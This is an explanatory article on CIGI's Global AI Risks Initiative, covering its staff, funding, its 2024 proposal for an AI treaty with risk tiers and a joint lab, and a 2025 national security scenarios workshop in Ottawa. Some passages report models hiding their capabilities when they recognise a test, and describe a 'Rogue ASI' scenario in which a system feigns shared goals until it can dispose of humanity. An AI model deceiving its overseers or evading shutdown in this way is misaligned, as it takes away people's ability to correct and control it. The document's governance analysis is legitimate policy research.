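# CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative and its proposals for governing catastrophic AI risk

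## The Initiative, its director and its place within CIGI

The Global AI Risks Initiative is a small programme at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. Its staff design international agreements and institutions for dangers from artificial intelligence that no state can manage alone. They focus mostly on catastrophic misuse of AI, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen, and loss of human control over AI systems. Since 2024 the Initiative has published a proposal for a global AI treaty, a report on a scenarios workshop it ran with the Canadian government, and a paper on an AI laboratory that several states would run together. Its executive director, Duncan Cass-Beggs, co-wrote all three.

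### CIGI and the mandate

Jim Balsillie, then co-chief executive of BlackBerry maker Research In Motion, founded CIGI in 2001 with a gift of $20 million. His co-chief executive, Mike Lazaridis, added $10 million, and the Canadian government matched the combined sum in 2003. CIGI's researchers first worked on international relations and the world economy, and later moved towards data, digital security and AI. Paul Samson, CIGI's president since September 2022, previously spent nearly 25 years in the federal government, including a post at the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. That office co-hosted the Initiative's workshop in 2025.

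CIGI's *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024) lists the government of Canada, the government of Ontario and Balsillie as supporters in its credits. Ontario's inclusion is a little odd because the province ended its annual grant of about $3.2 million in 2019. CIGI then cut 32 jobs in two rounds and reduced its annual budget from $12 million to $8 million, though it still held about $175 million in assets. The acknowledgement may refer to earlier contributions, since Ontario helped pay for the campus.

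CIGI describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, in a description reproduced in Research Impact Canada's *Centre for International Governance Innovation*. But the federal government supports CIGI and is also one of the audiences the Initiative most wants to persuade. Each report carries a notice that the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of CIGI or its board, so a treaty proposal from Cass-Beggs is not CIGI's position or Canada's. Other people at CIGI approach AI quite differently. Cass-Beggs joined a specialist in AI protectionism and a human rights lawyer for the group essay *Can We Have Our AI Cake and Eat It Too?*, by Aaronson, Alegre and colleagues.

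*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues 2024), a treaty proposal, sets out the Initiative's mandate, and a 2026 report repeats it word for word. CIGI created the programme "to advance the international governance that will be needed to manage global AI risks". The staff are to do this by involving policy makers, AI researchers, governance experts and civil society, spreading an understanding of the risks, and developing policies that governments could actually adopt. As the words "will be needed" show, the Initiative assumes that AI requires new international governance, which is contested.

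The Initiative's launch date is unclear. The mandate statement doesn't give one, and the earliest dated CIGI document to mention the Initiative is the 2024 treaty paper. The Initiative must be somewhat older than the paper, since the paper credits four Initiative staff. Stephen Clare, one of the paper's lead authors, describes his job at the Initiative in a forum profile where the newest post is from October 2023, but the profile is undated and he could have written the description later.

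### What the Initiative fears, and why it wants agreements

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human proficiency in most or all cognitive tasks. In their February 2026 report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota picture it as a virtual worker who performs at expert level on anything a person can do at a computer. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that vastly exceeds human proficiency in most or all cognitive tasks. They concede that "vastly" is vague and suggest imagining a system that ends up more capable than all humans combined.

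They also expect AGI to be a short stage. Once one such system exists, its owner can run many copies at once, around the clock and at faster than human speed, and can set them to work on AI research. If that is right, a government that waits for AGI before it starts negotiating will have very little time left before ASI. This is a forecast, not part of the definition. Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves allow for a future in which AI outperforms people at many tasks but then stalls for years on a few key abilities.

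Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. In 2024 Cass-Beggs and colleagues described two ways this could happen. A system might be built so deeply into financial markets that switching it off would do serious damage, or it might copy itself faster than its operators could shut it down. Control could also be lost more slowly, as people hand over one decision after another because AI is quicker and cheaper, until people no longer matter to the economy or to politics. This can happen without any individual system disobeying anyone. The slower version appeared in a footnote in 2024, but by 2026 it was one of the six main security risks in the scenarios report.

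Catastrophic AI risk is less speculative than it was in 2024. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann 2026) reports that AI behaviour which undermines human control is now a major practical obstacle to safety testing. For example, a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. The paper's lead writers, Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They treat such behaviour as an early warning of loss of control, though a model that recognises a test is still far from one that nobody can switch off.

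Cass-Beggs and colleagues limit their case for a treaty to AI harms that cross borders. They write that national or local governments can handle many of AI's other problems. But a pathogen that terrorists design with AI in one country will infect people in others, and a cyberweapon can disrupt infrastructure anywhere, so even a government with excellent rules may fail to protect its citizens. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are one example of a cross-border risk. Casper and Mindermann point out that once these models are released, the risks spread internationally and irreversibly, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

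Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two states are each deciding whether to build a powerful system that they cannot reliably control. Going ahead looks better to each whatever the other does, because it wins a lead if the rival holds back, while holding back when the rival goes ahead means falling behind and still facing the danger from the rival's system. Both therefore go ahead, although both would have preferred that neither did. Cass-Beggs and da Mota see strong incentives of this kind for companies and governments, especially where they fear that competitors will not wait. An agreement removes the incentive only if each side can check that the other is complying.

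Whether states race to build ASI depends largely on whether they believe they could control it. A government that expects to keep control has a reason to race, while one convinced that an uncontrollable ASI would ruin its builder along with everyone else sees nothing to gain from building it first and needs only some assurance that its rivals have reached the same conclusion. This is probably why the mandate includes understanding the risks as well as developing policy options, since governments that don't understand the risks would have little interest in the policies.

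Any such agreement would work fully only if the leading AI powers, the United States and China, joined it. The Initiative also addresses middle powers, states with diplomatic and economic weight that are not leading AI powers, and its main example is Canada. People in Ottawa outside CIGI also use the term. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting at the British High Commission where policy advisers wanted these states to act together, perhaps under Canadian leadership.

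### Cass-Beggs and the foresight method

Cass-Beggs came to AI from general foresight work. According to the OECD's profile, *Duncan Cass-Beggs*, he held various policy posts in the Canadian public service and was director of strategic foresight at Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight office. From 2016 to 2022 he led the Strategic Foresight Unit at the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. His master's degree is in the politics of Africa and Asia. He is a policy generalist, and the Initiative's papers rely on the published work of AI researchers for technical questions.

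A foresight team picks the uncertainties that matter most, builds several contrasting futures from them, and asks how a given policy would fare in each, whereas a forecaster tries to work out which future is most likely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set likelihood aside for a while and consider of every scenario, "What if they occurred?" They include some futures because they look extreme, reasoning that governments have neglected those most. They hope to find measures that work in more than one future, and to notice dangers that nobody has planned for because everybody thinks them improbable.

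The treaty proposal also reflects this method. Cass-Beggs and colleagues planned to stress-test their measures under different scenarios and chose a form of treaty that states could extend as AI changed.

In advising governments, Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even if the chance of AGI or ASI within five years were only five percent, it would be irresponsible to have no plan, given the scale of the consequences. The five percent is an illustration, not their estimate. This seems a strong argument for contingency planning, which takes few resources. It is a weaker argument for drastic measures, such as forbidding everyone to build a whole class of systems, because the case for those depends heavily on the actual probability, which cannot be derived from a set of scenarios.

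The Initiative's view of how soon dangerous AI could arrive has shifted. In 2024 Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote of a small possibility that AI posing global-scale risks would arrive within the next few years. According to an undated Meetup notice for a talk by Cass-Beggs, most informed estimates placed AI capable of posing an extinction risk two to ten years away. By February 2026 he and da Mota thought that AGI and ASI could be as little as one or two years away.

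### Who has worked there

The Initiative's publication credits are the best record of its staff. The 2024 treaty paper lists Cass-Beggs as executive director, Stephen Clare and Zaheed Kara as senior research associates, and Dawn Dimowo as program manager. Cass-Beggs and Clare were the lead authors. CIGI's paper on the Global South, also from 2024, lists Matthew da Mota as both senior research associate and program manager, so at some point that year he took on Dimowo's title along with a research post. He and Cass-Beggs also wrote *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, arguing that Canada has the talent and institutions to lead on safe AI.

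Da Mota left in October 2025, the same month that Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) published *A Joint International AI Lab*. The notice of the paper gives no job title for Abhiram Reddy, who may have been an employee, a fellow or an outside collaborator.

The scenarios report of February 2026 credits only one current member of the Initiative, Cass-Beggs, so the programme seems to have shrunk from four credited staff to one in under two years. The report also credits three CIGI colleagues, Bruna dos Santos, Christo Hall and Emily Osborne, with research and analysis, which suggests that he can draw on staff from the rest of the think tank. He was still executive director that February, when he spoke to reporters at the India AI Impact Summit (The Tribune, *India has crucial role in pulling world together on AI*, 2026).

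Its former researchers have mostly stayed in the field:

- Clare now oversees research processes and programs at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, according to GovAI's *Stephen Clare*. He was also a lead writer of the second International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, which he discussed on a podcast, CSIS's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026).
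- Kara went to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, and led its work on AI in biosecurity and nuclear security. GovAI's *Zaheed Kara* has him there now as a research scholar on risk management for the most advanced AI.
- Da Mota joined the Canadian Shield Institute, which works on Canadian sovereignty and security. Queen's University's *Matthew da Mota* gives his title as research director for emerging technology and national security. He was in that post by June 2026, when The Wire Report's *Q&A* (2026) interviewed him about the institute's poor marks for the federal AI strategy on sovereignty.

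### Money and outside links

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended the only publicly known grant earmarked for the Initiative, $300,000 under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The funder's own text has no date, but Longterm Wiki's *Centre for International Governance Innovation*, a secondary source, puts the grant in July 2024, which fits the year of the treaty paper. The sum is small beside CIGI's budget and would pay a few salaries for a year or so. CIGI's general funds presumably cover the rest. Open Philanthropy had long regarded advanced AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, so its support shows that a like-minded funder found the project worthwhile but does not independently confirm the mandate's premise.

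The Initiative's links with other bodies are mainly through Cass-Beggs himself. The closest thing to a standing tie is his membership of the Expert Group on AI Futures at the OECD, his former employer. *Duncan Cass-Beggs*, a speaker page from the École normale supérieure (ENS), shows that he was due to speak in Paris on 11 February 2025 in a 75-minute session called "Building Trust in AI". The Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto centre for technology and society, organised the session, though a single conference session hardly amounts to a partnership.

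SCAI's *Duncan CASS-BEGGS* (2025) lists him as a contributor to the Singapore Conference on AI on 26 April 2025. He is also listed as a contributor to the research agenda that came out of it, the first Singapore Consensus. That agenda covers technical safety research, such as how to test AI systems and keep them under control, but not treaties. Casper and Mindermann's follow-up, published in July 2026, no longer lists Cass-Beggs but includes Clare as a contributor in an individual capacity, with the International AI Safety Report as his affiliation.

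## The 2024 proposal for a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges

The Initiative's June 2024 treaty paper proposes two linked agreements. One is a framework convention, which would set shared aims, principles and procedures and leave specific duties to later protocols. The other is the first of those protocols, a Protocol on AI Safety that would address catastrophic AI risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe their recommendations as preliminary, and they specify the institutions in much more detail than the rules those institutions would apply.

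### How a framework convention works

The usual example of a framework convention is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which states concluded in 1992. It set a shared aim of preventing dangerous human interference with the climate and included some general promises, but no binding limits on emissions. The parties then met regularly to negotiate further agreements, including the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits for industrialised countries.

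*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024), a legal study of whether a framework convention would suit AI, explains that such treaties normally contain objectives, broad commitments and standing bodies, including a conference of the parties. The broad commitments bind states from the start, even before anyone has specified what they require.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues chose a framework convention mainly for speed. States can agree on aims while they still disagree about issues such as how to share the income from AI, and can then negotiate the most urgent protocols first. Villalobos and Maas add that a single detailed treaty could lock states into outdated rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend. They also worry about ending up with two rival treaties, one among the United States and its allies on model safety and another, perhaps led by China, that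 stresses sharing the benefits. A broad convention could offer something to both groups.

Framework conventions, however, have a poor record on speed. The climate convention entered into force in 1994, the Kyoto Protocol eleven years later and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years later. The two main protocols on biodiversity took ten and twenty-one years. The one encouraging exception is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which states concluded less than three years after its parent convention. Villalobos and Maas also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states resort to a framework convention when they are deadlocked, so the hard bargaining is still to come.

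Cass-Beggs and colleagues reply that a core group of states could adopt the first protocol quickly and improve it later. They concede that this would require a much faster process than usual. If AGI is as close as Cass-Beggs has since come to believe, even a process as fast as the Montreal Protocol's would be too slow.

Villalobos and Maas would put specific duties into the convention wherever states already agree, start verification at once, and list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would leave most institutions to the protocols so that states can sign the convention sooner. Villalobos and Maas's hybrid approach seems better if states really do agree on some prohibitions, though every specific duty gives some government a reason not to sign.

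### The Council of Europe's convention

One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, began work on it in 2019, and GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) puts the negotiations at about two years from spring 2022. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three member states, have ratified it (Council of Europe, 2024). In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including Canada and the United States, but only one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a member state.

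After seven years the treaty is still not in force, and its duties are much lighter than those in the CIGI proposal. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use, which is the stage at which the Protocol on AI Safety would intervene.

States could in principle add a safety protocol to this convention, since its preamble allows for further instruments, but the membership rules make that unattractive. A state that took no part in drafting the convention, such as China, can join only by invitation, with the unanimous consent of the existing parties, although Cass-Beggs and colleagues described it in 2024 as open to all countries.

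### Three challenges and nine possible protocols

Cass-Beggs and colleagues see three challenges that no government can meet alone, and they sketch nine possible protocols, labelled A to I:

- **Sharing the benefits:** access to safe AI tools and skills (A), use of AI for global public goods such as vaccines (B), and a fair distribution of the gains (C).
- **Reducing the risks:** threats to public safety from weaponised AI or loss of control (D), concentrated power over AI (E), AI with extreme powers of persuasion (F), and military AI (G).
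- **Deciding legitimately:** a process for decisions about future AI that affect everyone (H), and a worldwide discussion of what AGI or sentient AI would mean (I).

Most of these get only a line or two, but the argument for benefit sharing is more developed. People more readily promise to share wealth they don't yet have, so Cass-Beggs and colleagues want commitments before the gains arrive. They point to the Windfall Clause, an earlier proposal under which AI companies would pledge to donate profits above some very high level, such as one percent of world output.

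The third challenge is that a small number of people at a few companies in rich countries now decide whether to build systems that could endanger everybody else. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would object that nobody gave these people the authority to make that decision, even if they made it well.

The proposal would start with Protocol D, the Protocol on AI Safety, because the possible harm includes millions or even billions of deaths, it could come within a few years, and all societies want to avoid it. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because rivals who share the fear may still race to develop AI.

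### The Protocol on AI Safety

The protocol would place three main duties on states. A state must not allow anyone under its effective control to develop or use an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community authorises it. It must follow and enforce common standards, for example on risk management and on companies that supply computing power. And it must cooperate with verification, including monitoring of AI facilities on its territory.

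How strictly the protocol treats a system depends on its risk tier, one of four levels of assessed global risk:

1. **Negligible risk.** There are no common rules, and each government regulates as it likes.
2. **Manageable risk.** Everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence. National authorities can issue it, but to global standards, which might include outside safety tests and protection against theft of the model's files.
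3. **Tolerable risk.** Only a joint lab, run by several states, may develop and run the system.
4. **Unacceptable risk.** Nobody may develop the system until better safety methods bring the risk down.

Five bodies would run this scheme. Suppose, for example, that a company wants to train a model that might help a novice make a dangerous virus. A scientific commission would estimate the risk from models of that type, using tests of dangerous capabilities and rough indicators such as the amount of computing power used in training. The tier would depend on how this estimate compares with the risk limits a political council has already set for each tier.

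A company that wants to build a tier-two model applies to a national licensing body accredited by an international agency and working to its standards. Companies cannot build tier-three models. The laboratory may build them, but only if the agency recommends it, the council authorises it and the likely global benefits justify the risk. Even the laboratory must wait before building a tier-four model.

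If the company goes ahead without permission, the agency, which monitors both firms and states, recommends a response, and the council decides on enforcement such as sanctions. If the company's home state disputes the finding, an adjudicator hears the case and recommends remedies to the council. None of these bodies has a police force, so the home state has to stop the company. If it protects the company instead, the other states must rely on outside pressure.

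Cass-Beggs and colleagues want only one laboratory to be allowed to train the most powerful AI, because competing developers cut corners on safety. But whoever gained control of that laboratory would have no rival. Their safeguards are the council's approval, the requirement of global benefit and a principle that decisions about global risks need a representative process. Protocol E would deal with concentrated power directly, but Protocol D comes first, so the laboratory could open before states had agreed on rules against its abuse.

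One answer to this worry is that the alternative may be worse. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that without an agreement a private company will probably build ASI, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to progress towards ASI. Their argument is a reason not to leave things as they are, but it does not show that a single laboratory would be safe. The Initiative returned to the laboratory's design in 2025.

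### Slow progress and fast progress

Cass-Beggs and colleagues apply the protocol to two opposite scenarios. In the first, AI advances more slowly than expected and researchers find good ways to control it. National governments can manage most systems, and international rules cover a few basics, such as security against hackers and a ban on openly releasing models that could cause widespread harm. Few models, if any, go to the joint lab, and none are prohibited.

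In the second scenario, AI advances quickly and nobody knows how to control it reliably. Licensing must then stop everyone inside the system from building dangerous models and keep computing power away from everyone outside it. Many advanced systems go to the joint lab, which also refrains from training the most powerful models it could.

A strength of the proposal is that the same treaty would work whether AI progress is slow or fast, with only the tier assignments changing. But fast progress would require far more from governments. A standards body might be enough for slow progress, whereas fast progress would require control over the world's AI chips, which would take years to build and could not be left until an emergency. States that prepare only for slow progress would therefore be unable to carry out the treaty if progress were fast.

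### The nuclear benchmark

Cass-Beggs and colleagues set no numerical limits for AI risk, but suggest that governments look at other dangerous industries. The one figure they give is from nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage at a plant to be below 1 in 10,000 per year.

For a plant exactly at that limit, the chance of at least one such accident over 30 years is 1 − 0.9999^30, or about 0.3%. Across 100 such plants, if their risks are independent, the chance in any one year is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. Over 30 years it rises to about 26%.

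Societies can tolerate these odds partly because core damage doesn't always release much radiation, and because even a bad release leaves most of the world unharmed and able to learn from it. An AI catastrophe that harmed everyone would leave no unharmed part of the world to learn from it. If 100 AI systems each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing such a catastrophe, humanity would face about a 1% chance every year. Keeping the total to 1 in 10,000 would require limiting each system's chance to about 1 in a million. Because the tiers apply to individual systems, the council would also need a limit on their combined risk, but the paper doesn't propose one.

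Even a combined risk of 1 in 10,000 a year may be too high. With about eight billion people alive, that chance of killing everyone equals 800,000 expected deaths a year. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let governments weigh risks against benefits such as faster medical progress, and very large benefits might outweigh that. But their principles also give weight to future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and are not counted in the 800,000.

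### Estimating the risk

A numerical limit is only as useful as the estimates regulators compare with it. Where scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a reasonable range of estimates, with the most conservative ones informing the decision.

Suppose, for illustration, that the council licenses systems with a yearly risk of catastrophe below 1 in 1,000,000, reserves those between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000 for the joint lab, and prohibits anything riskier. Three teams estimate a planned model's yearly risk at 1 in 10,000,000, 1 in 2,000,000 and 1 in 5,000. Two of the estimates are low enough for a licence, but the conservative rule uses the highest, so the model falls in tier four and is prohibited. If further research lowered that estimate to 1 in 50,000, the joint lab could build the model.

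This gives developers a strong reason to pay for better risk research, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues intend. It also gives developers a reason to get the most worried team excluded from the "reasonable" range, so whoever defines that range will have a lot of power.

In 2024 Cass-Beggs and colleagues thought that reliable, transparent and reproducible ways to evaluate a model's risk might appear within a few years. Evidence from late 2026 is discouraging. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the testing organisation METR that the abilities AI needs to speed up AI research are also getting harder to measure. These abilities matter especially because they could turn AGI into ASI before a treaty body had time to react.

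Access to evidence is a further obstacle. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the AI company Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The commission would face the same difficulty with higher stakes, since it might have to ask governments to accept a prohibition based on evidence they could not see.

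The tiers can still work when measurement is poor, but the conservative rule then moves systems into higher tiers, where they are restricted to the joint lab or prohibited. This makes the protocol stricter, and probably makes it harder to persuade the states whose companies lead the field to accept it.

### Verification, outsiders and MIRI's halt

Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that many tools for checking compliance are not ready. Inspectors might have to find out how people are using computing power worldwide. The paper leaves the method to further research, while Scher and colleagues give a much more definite answer.

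Their agreement would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations in total, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is low enough that it would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24. Intelligence agencies and police would help locate existing AI chips, and any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

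An inspector can count chips more easily than estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but a fixed limit on computing goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. They would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards ASI, which the CIGI paper does not propose.

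States that don't join are a problem for both schemes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would begin with a core group and eventually apply the protocol to everyone, but they say how to attract states is still an open question. Villalobos and Maas suggest tying market access and some of AI's benefits to compliance. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They would put the United States and China in charge from the start, deny chips to states outside the agreement and, if sanctions failed, disrupt dangerous projects by other means. These measures would make the halt more credible but could also start a war.

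Scher and colleagues reject both licensing and a joint project as ways to reach ASI in the near future. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align such a system with human values. Cass-Beggs co-wrote one of the licensing proposals they cite. The two approaches may differ less in practice than they seem to. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. If the commission accepted a similar figure for ASI, tier four would prohibit ASI too, until safety methods improved. The larger disagreement is over whether to wait for the risk assessments. Scher and colleagues would stop first, because they doubt that anyone can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system.

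They also acknowledge that the political will for a halt does not exist, and they propose a staged approach that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. The CIGI proposal would be somewhat easier to adopt, since governments could set up the commission and common licensing standards without first agreeing that ASI would be fatal.

### Uptake

It is unclear whether any government or UN body has taken up the proposal. Its documented influence is among scholars. Villalobos and Maas present their chapter as a complement to it, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends its own treaty, cites it alongside other proposals. The proposal did not influence the Council of Europe's convention, whose text was already public when the paper appeared.

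The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an obvious place to raise the idea at the UN. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recommends six outcomes for that forum, none of which is a framework convention. The closest to the Initiative's concerns is a common framework for evaluating the most advanced AI.

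## The 2025 national security scenarios workshop with the Canadian government

The treaty proposal is meant for states that already accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but most governments are still working out what to prepare for. On 26 March 2025, the Initiative and the Privy Council Office held a one-day workshop in Ottawa to discuss that question with Canadian security officials.

### The day in Ottawa

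About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for or who else was in the room. The rule means officials can speculate more freely, but readers of the resulting report can't tell whether an alarming remark came from an intelligence officer or a software executive, or how many others agreed with it.

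Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote the scenarios and sent them to participants in a background paper before the workshop. In their account, the workshop's overarching finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of AI futures, including AGI or ASI within five years. But the organisers had supplied the ASI scenarios as a starting point, so the workshop could show how officials would react to ASI, not whether ASI was coming. Participants could comment on a draft of the report, though the final version does not necessarily reflect all their views.

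The report came out about a year after the workshop, but the exact month is uncertain. It cites an OECD paper from February 2026, so it almost certainly didn't come out before then. It may have come out in March rather than February, because flyingpenguin's blog post *The AI Crisis Is the Governance* (2026), which refers to March 2026, counts it among three CIGI reports that "landed this month".

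### From 30 combinations to five scenarios

Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the scenarios from three uncertainties:

- **Capabilities in 2030.** AI may have stalled near its present level, reached a plateau, kept advancing fast without reaching AGI, accelerated to AGI, or grown exponentially to ASI.
- **Controllability.** People can either reliably control the systems or they cannot.
- **Competition.** The frontier may have many developers, two close rivals, or a single leader whom nobody can catch.

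Five paths, two levels of control and three patterns of competition give 30 combinations. The report keeps five, mostly by favouring extreme futures, and three of those five therefore involve ASI. It assigns no probabilities to the scenarios, so this share is not an estimate of the chance that ASI will arrive by 2030. At the India summit in February 2026, Cass-Beggs said that the world was least prepared for AGI and ASI, according to Republic World's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

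They merged the plateau and fast-progress scenarios because people living through a plateau could not know whether a breakthrough was about to end it. They left out AGI as a separate scenario because they expect it to be a passing stage. They kept only the controllable versions of the less advanced systems because such systems should be easier to control, and because reliable AI spreads further, which creates more opportunities for misuse and more dependence on it.

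They also kept controllable ASI, although they consider it highly unlikely on short timelines, because some companies and policy makers are counting on it. This was a good decision because it lets them show that even completely solving the control problem could end in war or tyranny.

Leaving out AGI is more doubtful. It assumes that an AGI's owner could quickly run enough copies to reach ASI, but chips and electricity might be too scarce. Participants in one group raised such limits. If several years passed between AGI and ASI, governments would face mass automation without ASI, and none of the five scenarios covers that.

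The scenarios also omit AI that falls short of AGI but is hard to control. This combination probably deserved its own scenario, given the control problems that the Singapore Consensus reported in July 2026.

### Five versions of 2030

In **AI Stall**, AI is only slightly more capable than in 2026, but it is much more reliable and almost everyone uses it. Nobody expects AGI before 2050. The main danger is misuse, since cheap AI helps cyberattackers and bioterrorists more than it helps defenders. Governments should promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences and help workers whose jobs disappear. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider a stall highly unrealistic and include it to show how much adoption alone would change.

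In **Precarious Precipice**, AI agents complete complex tasks that would take an expert hours or days, especially in coding and engineering. Millions of humanoid robots work in factories and other specialised jobs. A few bottlenecks still prevent AGI, and experts disagree about whether progress is slowing or speeding up. A country that adopts AI too slowly falls behind economically and militarily, while one that adopts it too widely becomes dependent on fragile systems and gradually hands its decisions to machines. No country can keep to a sensible middle course while its competitors rush ahead, so the recommended response is coordinated regulation, along with monitoring of AI research and the ability to pause it.

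A footnote to this scenario describes what may be the best future in the report, in which governments deliberately create the plateau by banning AGI and ASI until researchers can control them. Society would keep the benefits of advanced AI without being one breakthrough away from ASI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota concede that such a ban would be hard to maintain.

In **Hypercompetition**, several companies or states each control an ASI. In one version, five companies compete, two American and two Chinese among them. In the other, the American and Chinese governments have one ASI each. The main danger is a catastrophic war, especially early on, when neither side can judge the other's strength. The two powers might instead settle into a stable standoff, particularly if their ASIs advise them that peace benefits both. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend international cooperation to limit conflict, and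 democratic state control of AI companies before any company can use an ASI to take control of the state.

In the **Hyperpower** scenario, the owner of a single controllable ASI uses it to sabotage every rival project. The danger is permanent global tyranny by whichever faction controls the system. The recommended response is to build checks and balances inside companies and governments, and to consider placing ASI under joint international control.

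In **Rogue ASI**, nobody controls the system. It pretends to share human goals until it has its own factories and no longer needs human help, then disposes of humanity. The recommended response is to prevent anyone from building it. Governments should also have last-resort plans to isolate or destroy the data centre, and if necessary shut down the internet, before the system becomes too strong.

### What the participants said

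The appendix reports seven discussions because the organisers divided Hypercompetition into corporate and state versions and Hyperpower into American and Chinese ones. If each participant joined only one discussion, each group had about four members.

Participants in the AI Stall group thought that adoption alone would transform national security, and feared that security services would be too slow to notice. The Precarious Precipice group described AGI as "always one innovation away" and worried that people would forget how to do automated work by hand. They proposed licences for AI developers and an incident-reporting system like the one in aviation.

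In the corporate version of Hypercompetition, some participants expected governments to nationalise ASI once they understood its strategic importance. The group on rival states compared its scenario to the Cold War and feared that a state could attack pre-emptively if it misjudged who was ahead.

The American Hyperpower group had a similar fear. Several members saw nuclear war as the main risk, because a rival might strike before the gap grew too wide. Participants added that a false belief that somebody had ASI could be as destabilising as somebody actually having it. They also imagined that the controlling country might pretend to destroy its ASI and continue in secret, so any treaty would need inspectors to rule this out.

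Participants who considered a Chinese ASI found no benefits. Some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen" and predicted world war, the destruction of Taiwan and total surveillance. Several thought an American ASI would be less dangerous because the United States was Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that, some answered that Canada should hope to be on its good side. They proposed diplomacy and pressure from allied countries to obtain safe terms of use.

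This contrast is a problem for the Initiative, which wants the United States and China to cooperate. Officials who think a Chinese ASI would mean the end of the world have a strong reason to support an American race to build one first. The American group's discussion suggests that an American win might not make Canada safe either.

The Rogue ASI group expected events to move faster than governments could decide. Its members considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation. They suggested stockpiles, citizen defence brigades and backup systems that work without computers, and some wanted to try negotiating with the ASI. They put the most emphasis on preventing the scenario through international agreements, which weaker AI agents might help monitor, even between hostile states. The group concluded that no benefit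 of AI could justify the risk, though members thought rivalry between states might drive development anyway.

In the closing session, one participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest actors controlled ASI. This observation is awkward for the Initiative, whose treaty proposal would allow only one laboratory to train the most powerful AI.

### "No regrets" and "necessary bets"

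Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort their policies into two groups. "No regrets" policies, such as hardening computer systems against cyberattack and protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous AI practices, would help in most or all of the scenarios. "Necessary bets" matter mainly in one scenario but may be essential there. They include a new system for distributing income in case AI causes extreme job losses, and an international ability to stop anyone from building ASI until there is enough evidence that people can control it.

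Governments would normally carry out the first group and only draw up plans for the second. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want them to start implementing both as soon as possible. AI capabilities could jump, and an international monitoring system that takes years to negotiate would be no use if work on it began after the jump. They describe the costs as modest compared with the stakes.

That seems right for studies, emergency plans and early diplomacy. It seems less plausible for a worldwide monitoring system or a new way of distributing income, and the report contains no cost estimates. Some of the bets also conflict. The policies for AI Stall include removing regulatory barriers to rapid adoption, while those for Precarious Precipice include international limits on overall automation, if needed. A government can plan for both scenarios, and it can encourage AI in offices while keeping it away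 from nuclear launch decisions, but it can't fully pursue faster automation while also capping it.

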